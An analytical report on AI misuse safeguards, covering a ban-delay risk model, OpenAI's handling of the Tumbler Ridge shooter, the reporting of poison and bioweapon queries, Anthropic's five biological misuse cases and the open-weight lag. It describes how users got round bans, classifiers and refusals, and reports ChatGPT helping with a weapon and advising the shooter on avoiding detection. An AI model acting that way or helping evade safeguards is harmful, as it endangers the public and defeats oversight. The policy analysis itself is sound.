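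In a simplified example with assumed numbers, ten people a year attempt an attack. With an unprotected model, the work takes 20 weeks, 20% of the plotters persist that long, and one in ten of those succeeds, which gives 0.2 successful attacks a year (10 × 0.2 × 0.1). If the company bans each plotter ten times and each return takes two weeks, the work takes 40 weeks. Only 5% persist that long, so the number of successful attacks falls to 0.05 a year. If 0.02 attacks a year would succeed without the model, the protected model adds 0.03 a year, compared with 0.18 for the unprotected one.

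But if each return takes one day, the ten bans add only about ten days. Perhaps 18% of the plotters would persist, and the protected model would add 0.16 attacks a year, nearly as many as with no safeguards. Almost all the benefit in the first calculation came from assuming that a return takes two weeks.

The time a determined criminal needs to regain access after a ban is partly a guess, because honest testers can't steal a customer's key to measure it. The company has to rely on expert judgment for this input, as well as for the number of attempts, the damage, people's patience and the chance of success without the model. The best-measured input is the time testers need to get past the other safeguards, although it depends on how skilled and motivated the testers are.

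Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they say all of them can be made cautious enough to avoid understating the risk. They treat attempts as independent and assume that AI affects the risk only through the time an attack takes. They also assume that a novice who meets resistance keeps making the same requests in the same order. Their model may underestimate the benefit of a ban because it counts the ban only as a delay, and an investigator might identify the person in the meantime. The model measures the risk that one company's AI adds, so a plotter who finishes the project with a competitor's AI doesn't count against the first company.

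The company in the example also gives itself a month to fix its safeguards if a new jailbreak defeats them. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and the researchers leave such threats for future work.

They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and apply it only to novices with less than $30,000. A skilled group might need fewer answers and could afford more accounts. Ten bans might not delay a state if its staff had other accounts ready, as Alibaba apparently did.

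## What happens after a dangerous user is found?

A company that finds someone apparently planning an attack can ban the account, report the user to the authorities, or do both. A ban protects the service and may slow the person down. But if the police are told whom to look for, they can, within legal limits, search a house, take away a gun or arrest someone, which an AI company can't do.

OpenAI has some milder options. If its staff see signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations, it may alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts. Both options work only if someone has set them up beforehand, which a person planning a murder is unlikely to do.

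### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and sent it to human reviewers. She had reportedly discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, she had also described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police.

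OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. Under the referral rule on its website, quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), the company "may" go to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning".

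The people suing OpenAI claim that a safety team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders overruled it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the suits attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Neither side disputes that staff considered a referral and that OpenAI didn't make one.

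Van Rootselaar opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on her chat history, describes repeated conversations about building and using firearms between June 2025 and February 2026. When she uploaded a photo of an ammunition magazine she had made, ChatGPT called it "super cute" and later offered to help fix a fault in it. It also estimated how many people a gunman might kill and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, according to an earlier Mother Jones article cited in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

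OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it didn't catch her. The company found her second account only after her name became public. It isn't clear whether any classifier had flagged the new conversations by then. If none had, OpenAI failed at more than detecting ban evasion, because months of talk about guns and mass shootings should have attracted attention even on a new account.

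On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. The attack was far smaller than the disasters that the companies' rules on biological and chemical weapons are meant to prevent, but it shows that a company can detect and ban a dangerous user without preventing an attack.

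It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and apprehended her under mental-health law more than once. SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026) adds that the police had temporarily removed guns from her home. They might have learned little from an OpenAI report that they didn't already suspect. Or it might have persuaded them that she was thinking about killing strangers, which they may not have learned from their earlier visits.

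### What OpenAI changed

Eleven days after the shooting, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned the account and decided not to refer it to the police. On 26 February O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account to the police under its revised rules if it discovered the account today.

Under the old standard, a user who never mentioned a target, a method or a date could seem too harmless to act on. Under the revised criteria, such a user can still count as a possible risk of imminent violence, and mental-health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

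O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer Van Rootselaar's account is encouraging but hard to test, because the company already knew what Van Rootselaar had gone on to do. The revised rules would have to distinguish that account from similar ones whose owners never hurt anyone, and O'Leary didn't say how many of those OpenAI would now report.

She also wrote that OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, apparently before the shooting. If so, reviewing old bans under the new criteria might have brought the case up again in time. She did not mention such a review in her letter. Reviewing every old case would take a lot of work, but a company could limit the review to users it had banned for planning violence.

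### Lawsuits and inquiries

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 more plaintiffs followed in September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The company filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

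The province sued three days after Weichel's article appeared. It wants OpenAI to pay the exceptional costs of the tragedy, including a replacement for the school, which the community is demolishing. Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026) reports that it also wants ChatGPT to end some violent conversations automatically and independent auditors to check OpenAI's safety practices. The province's government changed in November, and CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged her successors to continue the suit.

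On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Corley ordered the parties to publish nearly complete versions of the complaints, with the working instructions for weapons removed, by 8 December. The full chat records will take longer because the parties must first propose what to black out.

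British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating too. In September, he ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies and its interactions with Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has challenged the order in court. So most of what outsiders know about the June 2025 decision still comes from OpenAI's statements, leaks and the claims of people suing it.

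OpenAI faces a similar suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it couldn't have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the conversations and debated calling the police. If a court decides that OpenAI had a duty to warn, other AI companies may start reporting more users even without new legislation.

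### Hundreds of questions about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Most of the questions concerned poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate" (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI employees thought even a high-school biology student could have followed some of them. The company banned the users but reportedly didn't tell the authorities about any of them.

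The newspaper's sources were current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives had told staff the models shouldn't refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It also said it reports such queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

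Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* notes that the newspaper couldn't establish whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbot's limits. Many may have been curious, and some may have been researchers checking the safeguards. But one user, after receiving a detailed explanation of how to make a poison, mentioned wanting to kill their parents. This could have been a tasteless joke. OpenAI could judge it only from the conversation, whereas the police could have found out whether the user had bought any ingredients.

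The experts' review shows that ChatGPT gave accurate answers, but not that any of the users could have made a weapon or tried to. OpenAI's monitoring found these users, though apparently after ChatGPT had answered many of them.

If the report is right, OpenAI judged that none of several hundred people posed a credible danger. That is possible, since serious poisoners are rare and a false positive can send the police to an innocent person's home. But nobody outside the company can check this judgment, because OpenAI hasn't published the cases or explained how it assessed them.

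Requiring an imminent risk also suits shootings better than biological weapons. A gunman with a weapon at home can attack within hours of deciding to. A biological weapon may take months of work, so the danger may not look imminent while the person is still asking questions. By the time an attack is close, he may no longer need the chatbot, so the company may have nothing left to detect. A referral rule for mass-casualty weapons should consider how serious and credible a project is, even if an attack seems far off.

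### Should companies report more people?

OpenAI typically makes only 15 to 30 police referrals a year, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' brief summary of another Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI says it serves hundreds of millions of people. Assuming a cautious figure of 300 million users, even 30 referrals a year would be one for every ten million users. Some employees reportedly wanted to make more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

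Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should decide whether a threat is credible. The Tumbler Ridge case supports his view. The police knew about the visits to Van Rootselaar's home but had never seen the violent conversations that OpenAI had read, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about the visits. Either might have dismissed the evidence it had, but a referral would have given the police both pieces.

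A simple calculation shows how the size of the possible harm affects the case for referring someone:

expected deaths prevented per referral = *p* × *s* × *d*

To estimate how many deaths a referral prevents on average, multiply the chance that the user would carry out an attack by the chance that the referral stops it and by the number of people it would kill. For illustration, suppose one flagged user in 1,000 would carry out a shooting that kills eight people, and police stop a quarter of the shooters reported to them. Each referral then prevents 0.002 deaths on average, or one death for every 500 referrals. Now suppose that only one flagged user in a million would succeed in an attack, but that it would kill 10,000 people. With the same police success rate, each referral prevents 0.0025 deaths on average, or one for every 400 referrals.

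So a company could reasonably report someone who seems to be seeking a mass-casualty weapon on much weaker evidence than it would require for a possible shooter. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and the calculation leaves out the harm to people reported by mistake. At least 499 of every 500 people reported in the first example would never have attacked anyone, and practically everyone reported in the second would be harmless.

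For these people, a referral could lead to anything from a file they never learn about to armed officers at the door. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, written in response to the shooting, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) warns that low reporting standards would expose users to police investigations or worse. He also argues that the same standard would presumably apply to e-mails, text messages and online documents, so companies would be watching nearly everything people write. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and he wants companies to explain their processes publicly.

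Some users already object to the current level of review. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of misleading people about their privacy and letting "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If people expect a chatbot to call the police, some who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them may stop confiding in it and miss any encouragement it might have given them to seek help.

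More reports would also mean more work for the police. Bruno (2026), a cybersecurity expert who argues for regulation in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, predicts that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. An overloaded force might take longer to reach the few people who are dangerous, so beyond some number of reports, lowering the reporting threshold further could make the public less safe. That number is probably well above 30 a year worldwide, even if each report took a detective several weeks.

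Dangerous users could also move to services that monitor users less, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. The company would then lose the chance to warn anyone. A skilled group could switch easily and would have good reason to. But the threat of a referral may not drive everyone away. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT even after OpenAI had banned her, although she might have behaved differently if the police had also visited her.

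The evidence favors a somewhat lower threshold for referring users to the police, especially for mass-casualty weapons, and more openness about referrals. A company could publish how many people it refers, under which criteria and in how many countries, without identifying anyone. It would also need feedback from the police, because otherwise it learns about its worst mistakes from the news. If the police told OpenAI, for example, which reports had led to a seized weapon and which had wasted their time, it could adjust its criteria.

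### What the law requires

A law can require a company to report a dangerous user, a safety incident or both. Reporting a user gives the police a person to investigate, while reporting an incident alerts a regulator that a model or its safeguards have failed. An incident report may help prevent similar failures, but it usually doesn't help anyone find the user.

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report users who ask how to make weapons or who plan attacks. The Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services may disclose about the content of users' communications, but it lets them tell the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The Act may not cover chatbots. Judge Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that it applies to ChatGPT, although she was ruling only on whether to keep court documents secret.

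A Turkish article in DonanımHaber about the *Wall Street Journal*'s July investigation describes a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026. The bill would give developers of advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Neither measure would have required OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar.

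The European Union goes further by requiring a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty, in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. A European company with an account like Van Rootselaar's might well have had to report it. But the law defines hosting as storing information that users provide, and it isn't settled how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

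Canadian privacy law lets companies report users but doesn't force them to. Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains that a company "may" disclose personal information if it believes that someone could suffer significant harm or that a person will break the law.

Bill C-34, a federal bill still before Parliament in late September, would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful output, direct users in crisis to human help and publish safety plans. None of the duties that Bruno lists would require a company to call the police. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* reports that the new regulator would take about 18 months to set up if the bill passes. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney promised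 in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but that it was unclear whether he meant this bill.

The rules for child sexual abuse material are much stricter. An American provider that learns of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. Providers that knowingly fail to report it face fines. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in six months, while OpenAI reportedly makes 15 to 30 police referrals a year. The comparison is rough because the companies and offenses differ, but a legal duty and a central clearinghouse make reporting routine.

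Violence is harder to handle this way because a conversation about a shooting is usually legal, and the company has to guess what the user will do next. Possessing an abuse image, by contrast, is usually a crime in itself, and a fingerprint can confirm that the image is a known one. Even the American law on abuse material requires providers to report only apparent offenses, and lets them choose whether to report offenses that seem to be planned or imminent.

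That law also doesn't require providers to search for the material. They only have to report what they find, so a company that searches less has less to report. If lawmakers copied this design for violent users, they could reward the companies that monitor least. They could prevent this by also requiring companies to monitor conversations, but then Geist's objection to corporate surveillance would be even stronger.

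## What do the known biological cases show?

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To the company's knowledge, no private company in any industry had previously published evidence of such potential misuse of its own platform. Earlier evidence had come from academic research, governments, international organizations and journalists. Anthropic's cases show what working scientists asked for in their own projects, while some of the earlier evidence showed only what a chatbot would tell an expert testing it.

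Anthropic claims that the scientists in the five cases got around its restrictions on where people may use Claude, and that some of them also obscured the purpose of their research. The cases aren't foiled attacks, and Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

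### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The mosquito-borne virus can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. Work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research. It can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

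The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application.

The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists, with ties to both civilian and military institutions. The platform served countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and it used a zero data retention service, which hid what its customers were asking. The grant application would normally have gone through this platform. Anthropic doesn't explain how it saw the request, so luck may have played a part. The platform's developers also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts without zero data retention, which presumably let the investigators read some of those conversations.

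The developers knew that refusals bothered their customers, so they had the platform send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic hasn't said which model this was or whether it answered (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The classifier kept Claude from helping with the application, but the scientists may have gotten the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected with the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic, and told governments and the other affected AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and his customers were still reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention. He also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive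 models, with Claude writing much of the code.

The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents from it. The classifier had stopped the application but not this later work on the same project. Editing is a much smaller contribution than designing a study, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the uplift. Anthropic concluded from the documents that the scientists had gone beyond asking for money. The documents emphasized abilities that the altered virus had lost rather than gained, and Anthropic doesn't say whether this was an accurate description or a disguise.

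### Bird flu research on the weakest models

Also in May, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to study highly pathogenic avian influenza. The company doesn't say what alerted it. The researcher appeared to belong to a credible institution and had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

The project concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease beyond the airways. Such research could help health authorities recognize a pandemic strain early if one arises naturally, but it could also help someone create one. About half of the people with confirmed infections have died, and hardly anyone is immune. So far, the virus hasn't spread efficiently from person to person. Anthropic judged that the plan was at a very early stage, although the research group probably had samples of the virus.

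All the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. The company attributes this to its classifiers, which block such research on stronger models. It estimates that the uplift was limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study planning, and much smaller than a stronger model would have provided. "Clerical" may understate the help, since Claude also helped the researcher interpret experiments and decide which to do first. But neither model can perform biological research tasks at an expert's level.

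This is the best evidence in the five cases that safeguards can limit the uplift a trained scientist gets. When Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to another weak model, as one would expect if safeguards made the stronger ones useless for the project. But cost or habit could also explain the choice, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its classifiers had blocked the researcher on stronger models.

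This protection will also weaken over time unless Anthropic keeps adjusting it. As a company retires its older models, the weakest model it still offers tends to become more capable. The next researcher in this position may get an assistant that can do more than clerical work, so the safeguards on weak models will have to become stricter as those models improve.

Anthropic says it banned the users in all five cases, but it reports what happened next only in the first. The bird flu researcher, for example, may have stopped using Claude or opened a new account.

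### Three projects that the classifier allowed

In the third case, a reseller's customer had Claude draft a grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The reseller's account shared internet connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this is how it noticed the account.

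The scientists wanted to understand how these viruses disable the body's defenses, and to confirm that a virus becomes milder when it loses one such ability. Someone could use the results to weaken a virus or to strengthen one. The classifier didn't block the application because it was explicitly about weakening the virus.

Unlike the bird flu researcher, this scientist had help from a recent and capable model, Opus 5, which answers many of the biology questions Anthropic blocks on Fable 5. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the fallback options. Anthropic doesn't estimate the uplift in this case either. The draft probably saved a specialist a lot of time, but it didn't give the laboratory any practical skills it lacked. Whether anyone funded the research hasn't been reported.

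The last two researchers worked on toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One of them used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for generating improved versions. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But some of the molecules could cause paralysis and were related to toxins whose export many countries control. International assessments had already raised concerns about this class of toxins in the researcher's country, including the possible use of AI to make weapons from them.

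The other researcher redesigned various toxins for a national research program, again with largely medical aims, and worked on a protein from a virus that causes hemorrhagic fever. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports. The researcher told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and the viral protein vague.

In May, Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. It doesn't say how it found them, which models they used or how much Claude sped up their work.

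The classifier had let most of the toxin work through, as Anthropic intended. The company designed it to keep novices from getting information that would let them make known, potentially catastrophic biological weapons. These users weren't novices, and they were designing new molecules. Anthropic's earlier safeguards were similarly limited. It described the protections released with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as narrowly focused on certain tasks in weapons development.

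*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by the AI policy research organization GovAI, helps explain why a developer might have concentrated on novices. Biosecurity researchers initially expected language models mainly to "raise the floor" by making dangerous knowledge easier for novices to obtain, and specialized biological models to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design worse pathogens. But language models can now write code and operate the specialized models, so the same chatbot may help both groups. The venom researcher's system for generating molecules is the sort of project that used to be considered expert work.

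### Can anyone tell what the research is for?

From these cases, Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use research, so it can't allow all the beneficial work while preventing all the harm. Better training might help a classifier recognize the subject of a request more accurately, but it wouldn't reveal intent when the conversation contains no evidence of it, and a careful user can leave that evidence out. Anthropic argues that people who state a malicious purpose are therefore usually less sophisticated.

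Sometimes the user doesn't know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet program that developed biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only after they were promoted to an inner circle. A researcher outside that circle could have described his work honestly to a chatbot, and even a classifier that identified his intentions perfectly would have let him continue.

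The example is a fair warning, but it can also make almost any scientist look suspicious. If an innocent conversation is exactly what a secret weapons program would produce, nothing the scientist writes can clear him. To make progress, an investigator has to look for evidence that is more common among weapons researchers than among ordinary ones. The usual way to weigh such evidence is:

odds of weapons work after the evidence = odds before × (how often weapons researchers show this sign ÷ how often ordinary researchers show it)

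Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 biological projects in the countries Anthropic excludes serves a weapons program. Any scientist there who wants to use Claude has to get around the regional restriction, whether he is working on a vaccine or a weapon, so doing so leaves the chance that his project serves a weapons program at 1 in 1,000. Hiding the subject of the research is stronger evidence, because an ordinary scientist has less reason to do it. If weapons researchers are five times as likely to hide it, the chance rises to about 1 in 200 for a project whose subject is hidden.

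The vague progress reports in the toxin case are therefore more suspicious than the researcher's use of Claude from an excluded region. But the reports may have been vague for ordinary reasons, such as protecting unpublished results or following secrecy rules for defensive work. A platform that sends refused questions to another model is also ambiguous, since a virologist with a legitimate question would also be annoyed by a refusal.

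Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that the company didn't identify the projects or say how many had that potential. If most of the research is ordinary even at these institutions, a link to one of them is weak evidence of weapons work.

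The review can't show how much weapons research takes place on Claude, because it includes only activity that Anthropic could connect with an institution, and a secret program would try to avoid such a connection. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, makes the number sound more alarming by describing all of the roughly 35 efforts as potentially concerning, without mentioning that most were ordinary.

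### Weapons programs or scientists avoiding a restriction?

Outside experts disagree about what Anthropic found. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes two former US officials who read the cases before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens.

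Weber and Monarez both go further than Anthropic does. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that he didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing the research. Weber and Monarez may have other reasons for their view, but the published cases don't establish that any of the users was developing a weapon.

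Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program. The pathogens are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the US military also sponsors research on diseases that could affect its troops. This argument applies well to the chikungunya and bird flu projects but less well to the venom project, because controlling an epidemic doesn't require studying a paralyzing toxin. However, the search for new painkillers is an ordinary reason to study one.

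Koblentz accepts that evading Anthropic's controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons program. But it could also mean that ambitious scientists wanted the best available tools. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

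The published evidence supports Koblentz's reading better. His reading explains the fake accounts and the resellers without assuming a hidden program, and it fits the finding that most of the reviewed research was civilian. But the evidence doesn't prove that the scientists were harmless. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons program, Koblentz would look at the scientists' publications, their institution and its affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has an active program. Outsiders can't do this because Anthropic withheld the names. The company had a good reason, since a public accusation could ruin an innocent scientist's career or worse, but the public therefore has to rely on the company's account. The governments with which Anthropic shared its findings can investigate more easily.

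Weber makes a different argument that doesn't depend on a scientist's intentions. He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, so American companies should deny researchers in those countries access to such capable models. If he is right about these programs, one of them could use the results of a civilian study meant only to help cure a disease. But this reasoning would apply to much of biology, including published research that any government can already read. It also can't settle the five cases, because Anthropic hasn't said which countries they involve.

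Newspaper headlines have been less careful than the experts. The headline of Kanchwala's article, *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, presents as fact what Anthropic says it can't determine. "Blocked" is also too strong for much of what happened. The classifier blocked the chikungunya application, but the other projects received help until Anthropic banned the accounts.

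The cases also don't show anything about novices, because all five users were trained scientists or worked for them. Novices are a large part of what worries people about AI and biology. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed over 100 national security specialists (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*), and 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Anthropic's classifier targets novices, but the absence of a novice from five selected cases doesn't mean that it stopped any.

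### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic benefits if people take the more alarming view. Stories about foreign state scientists misusing Claude support its regional restrictions and its campaign for tighter controls on technology exports. Two days after it published the cases, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the United States in an essay to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), and the state-run Global Times called the essay a veiled attempt to contain China. Both were reacting to the essay, not the biological cases, but readers who distrust the essay will probably distrust the cases too.

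But Anthropic also loses paying customers when it enforces the restrictions, and some of what it disclosed is embarrassing. A banned operator returned within days, Claude helped him build a way around its own refusals, and the classifier let toxin research pass. Anthropic could have left these details out if it only wanted to advertise its vigilance, so they make it more likely that the events happened roughly as it describes them. Its choice of cases and its emphasis on state institutions still deserve some skepticism.

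Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the activity and publishing it. He added that these efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires companies to assess advanced models for serious biological risks. Gounder similarly points out that no American law required the disclosure. Another company with five similar cases could have kept them to itself, so the lack of earlier reports is weak evidence of how often such research takes place on other companies' models.

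Anthropic told Volz that it had erred on the side of caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. But it didn't have to make the difficult decision of whether the toxin research was acceptable, because its regional restrictions already barred both researchers from using Claude. An American virologist who submitted the same orthopoxvirus application would break no regional rule, and the classifier would presumably let the application through again. Anthropic would then have to judge the research on its merits. Its conclusion that only trusted users should have access to advanced biological capabilities is an attempt to make that judgment before the work begins.

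## How much misuse can these teams never see?

Anthropic was able to investigate the five biological projects because at least some of the work passed through accounts it could read. The operator of the chikungunya platform already sent refused requests to another company's model. If he had used only an open-weight model on his own computers, Anthropic would probably never have heard of him. Nobody can count misuse that no company records, but it is possible to work out who can avoid detection and how much help they can get while doing so.

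### Models that anyone can download

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, ban abusers, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that releasing a model's weights permanently removes these controls, because anyone can copy the model and run it privately. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals barely hindered the testers. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without refusing.

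The best open-weight models are only a little weaker than the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared them on an index that combines many tests of ability. It found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured the lag only in hacking. It gave the models 70 short problems, ranging from some that a data analyst might solve to others meant for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of February. In a longer test, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

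AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything other than hacking. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

Epoch AI's newer *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models trailed hosted ones in hacking by 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The gap may have widened since July, but the two organizations use different tests, so comparing their figures can't confirm it. Hosted models had also made an unusually large jump in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match it as quickly.

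A provider can withhold a particular ability only until open-weight models catch up. Suppose a hosted model released in January is the first that can help with a dangerous step, and its safeguards never fail. If open-weight models lag by four months, one of them can provide the same help in May. Someone who wants to act in February has to manage without that help, but someone with a two-year project loses four months at most, and nothing if he doesn't reach that step until summer. If copying Claude helps Chinese developers catch up, as Anthropic's experiments suggest it could, each failure to stop the copying also shortens the time that Claude's safeguards matter.

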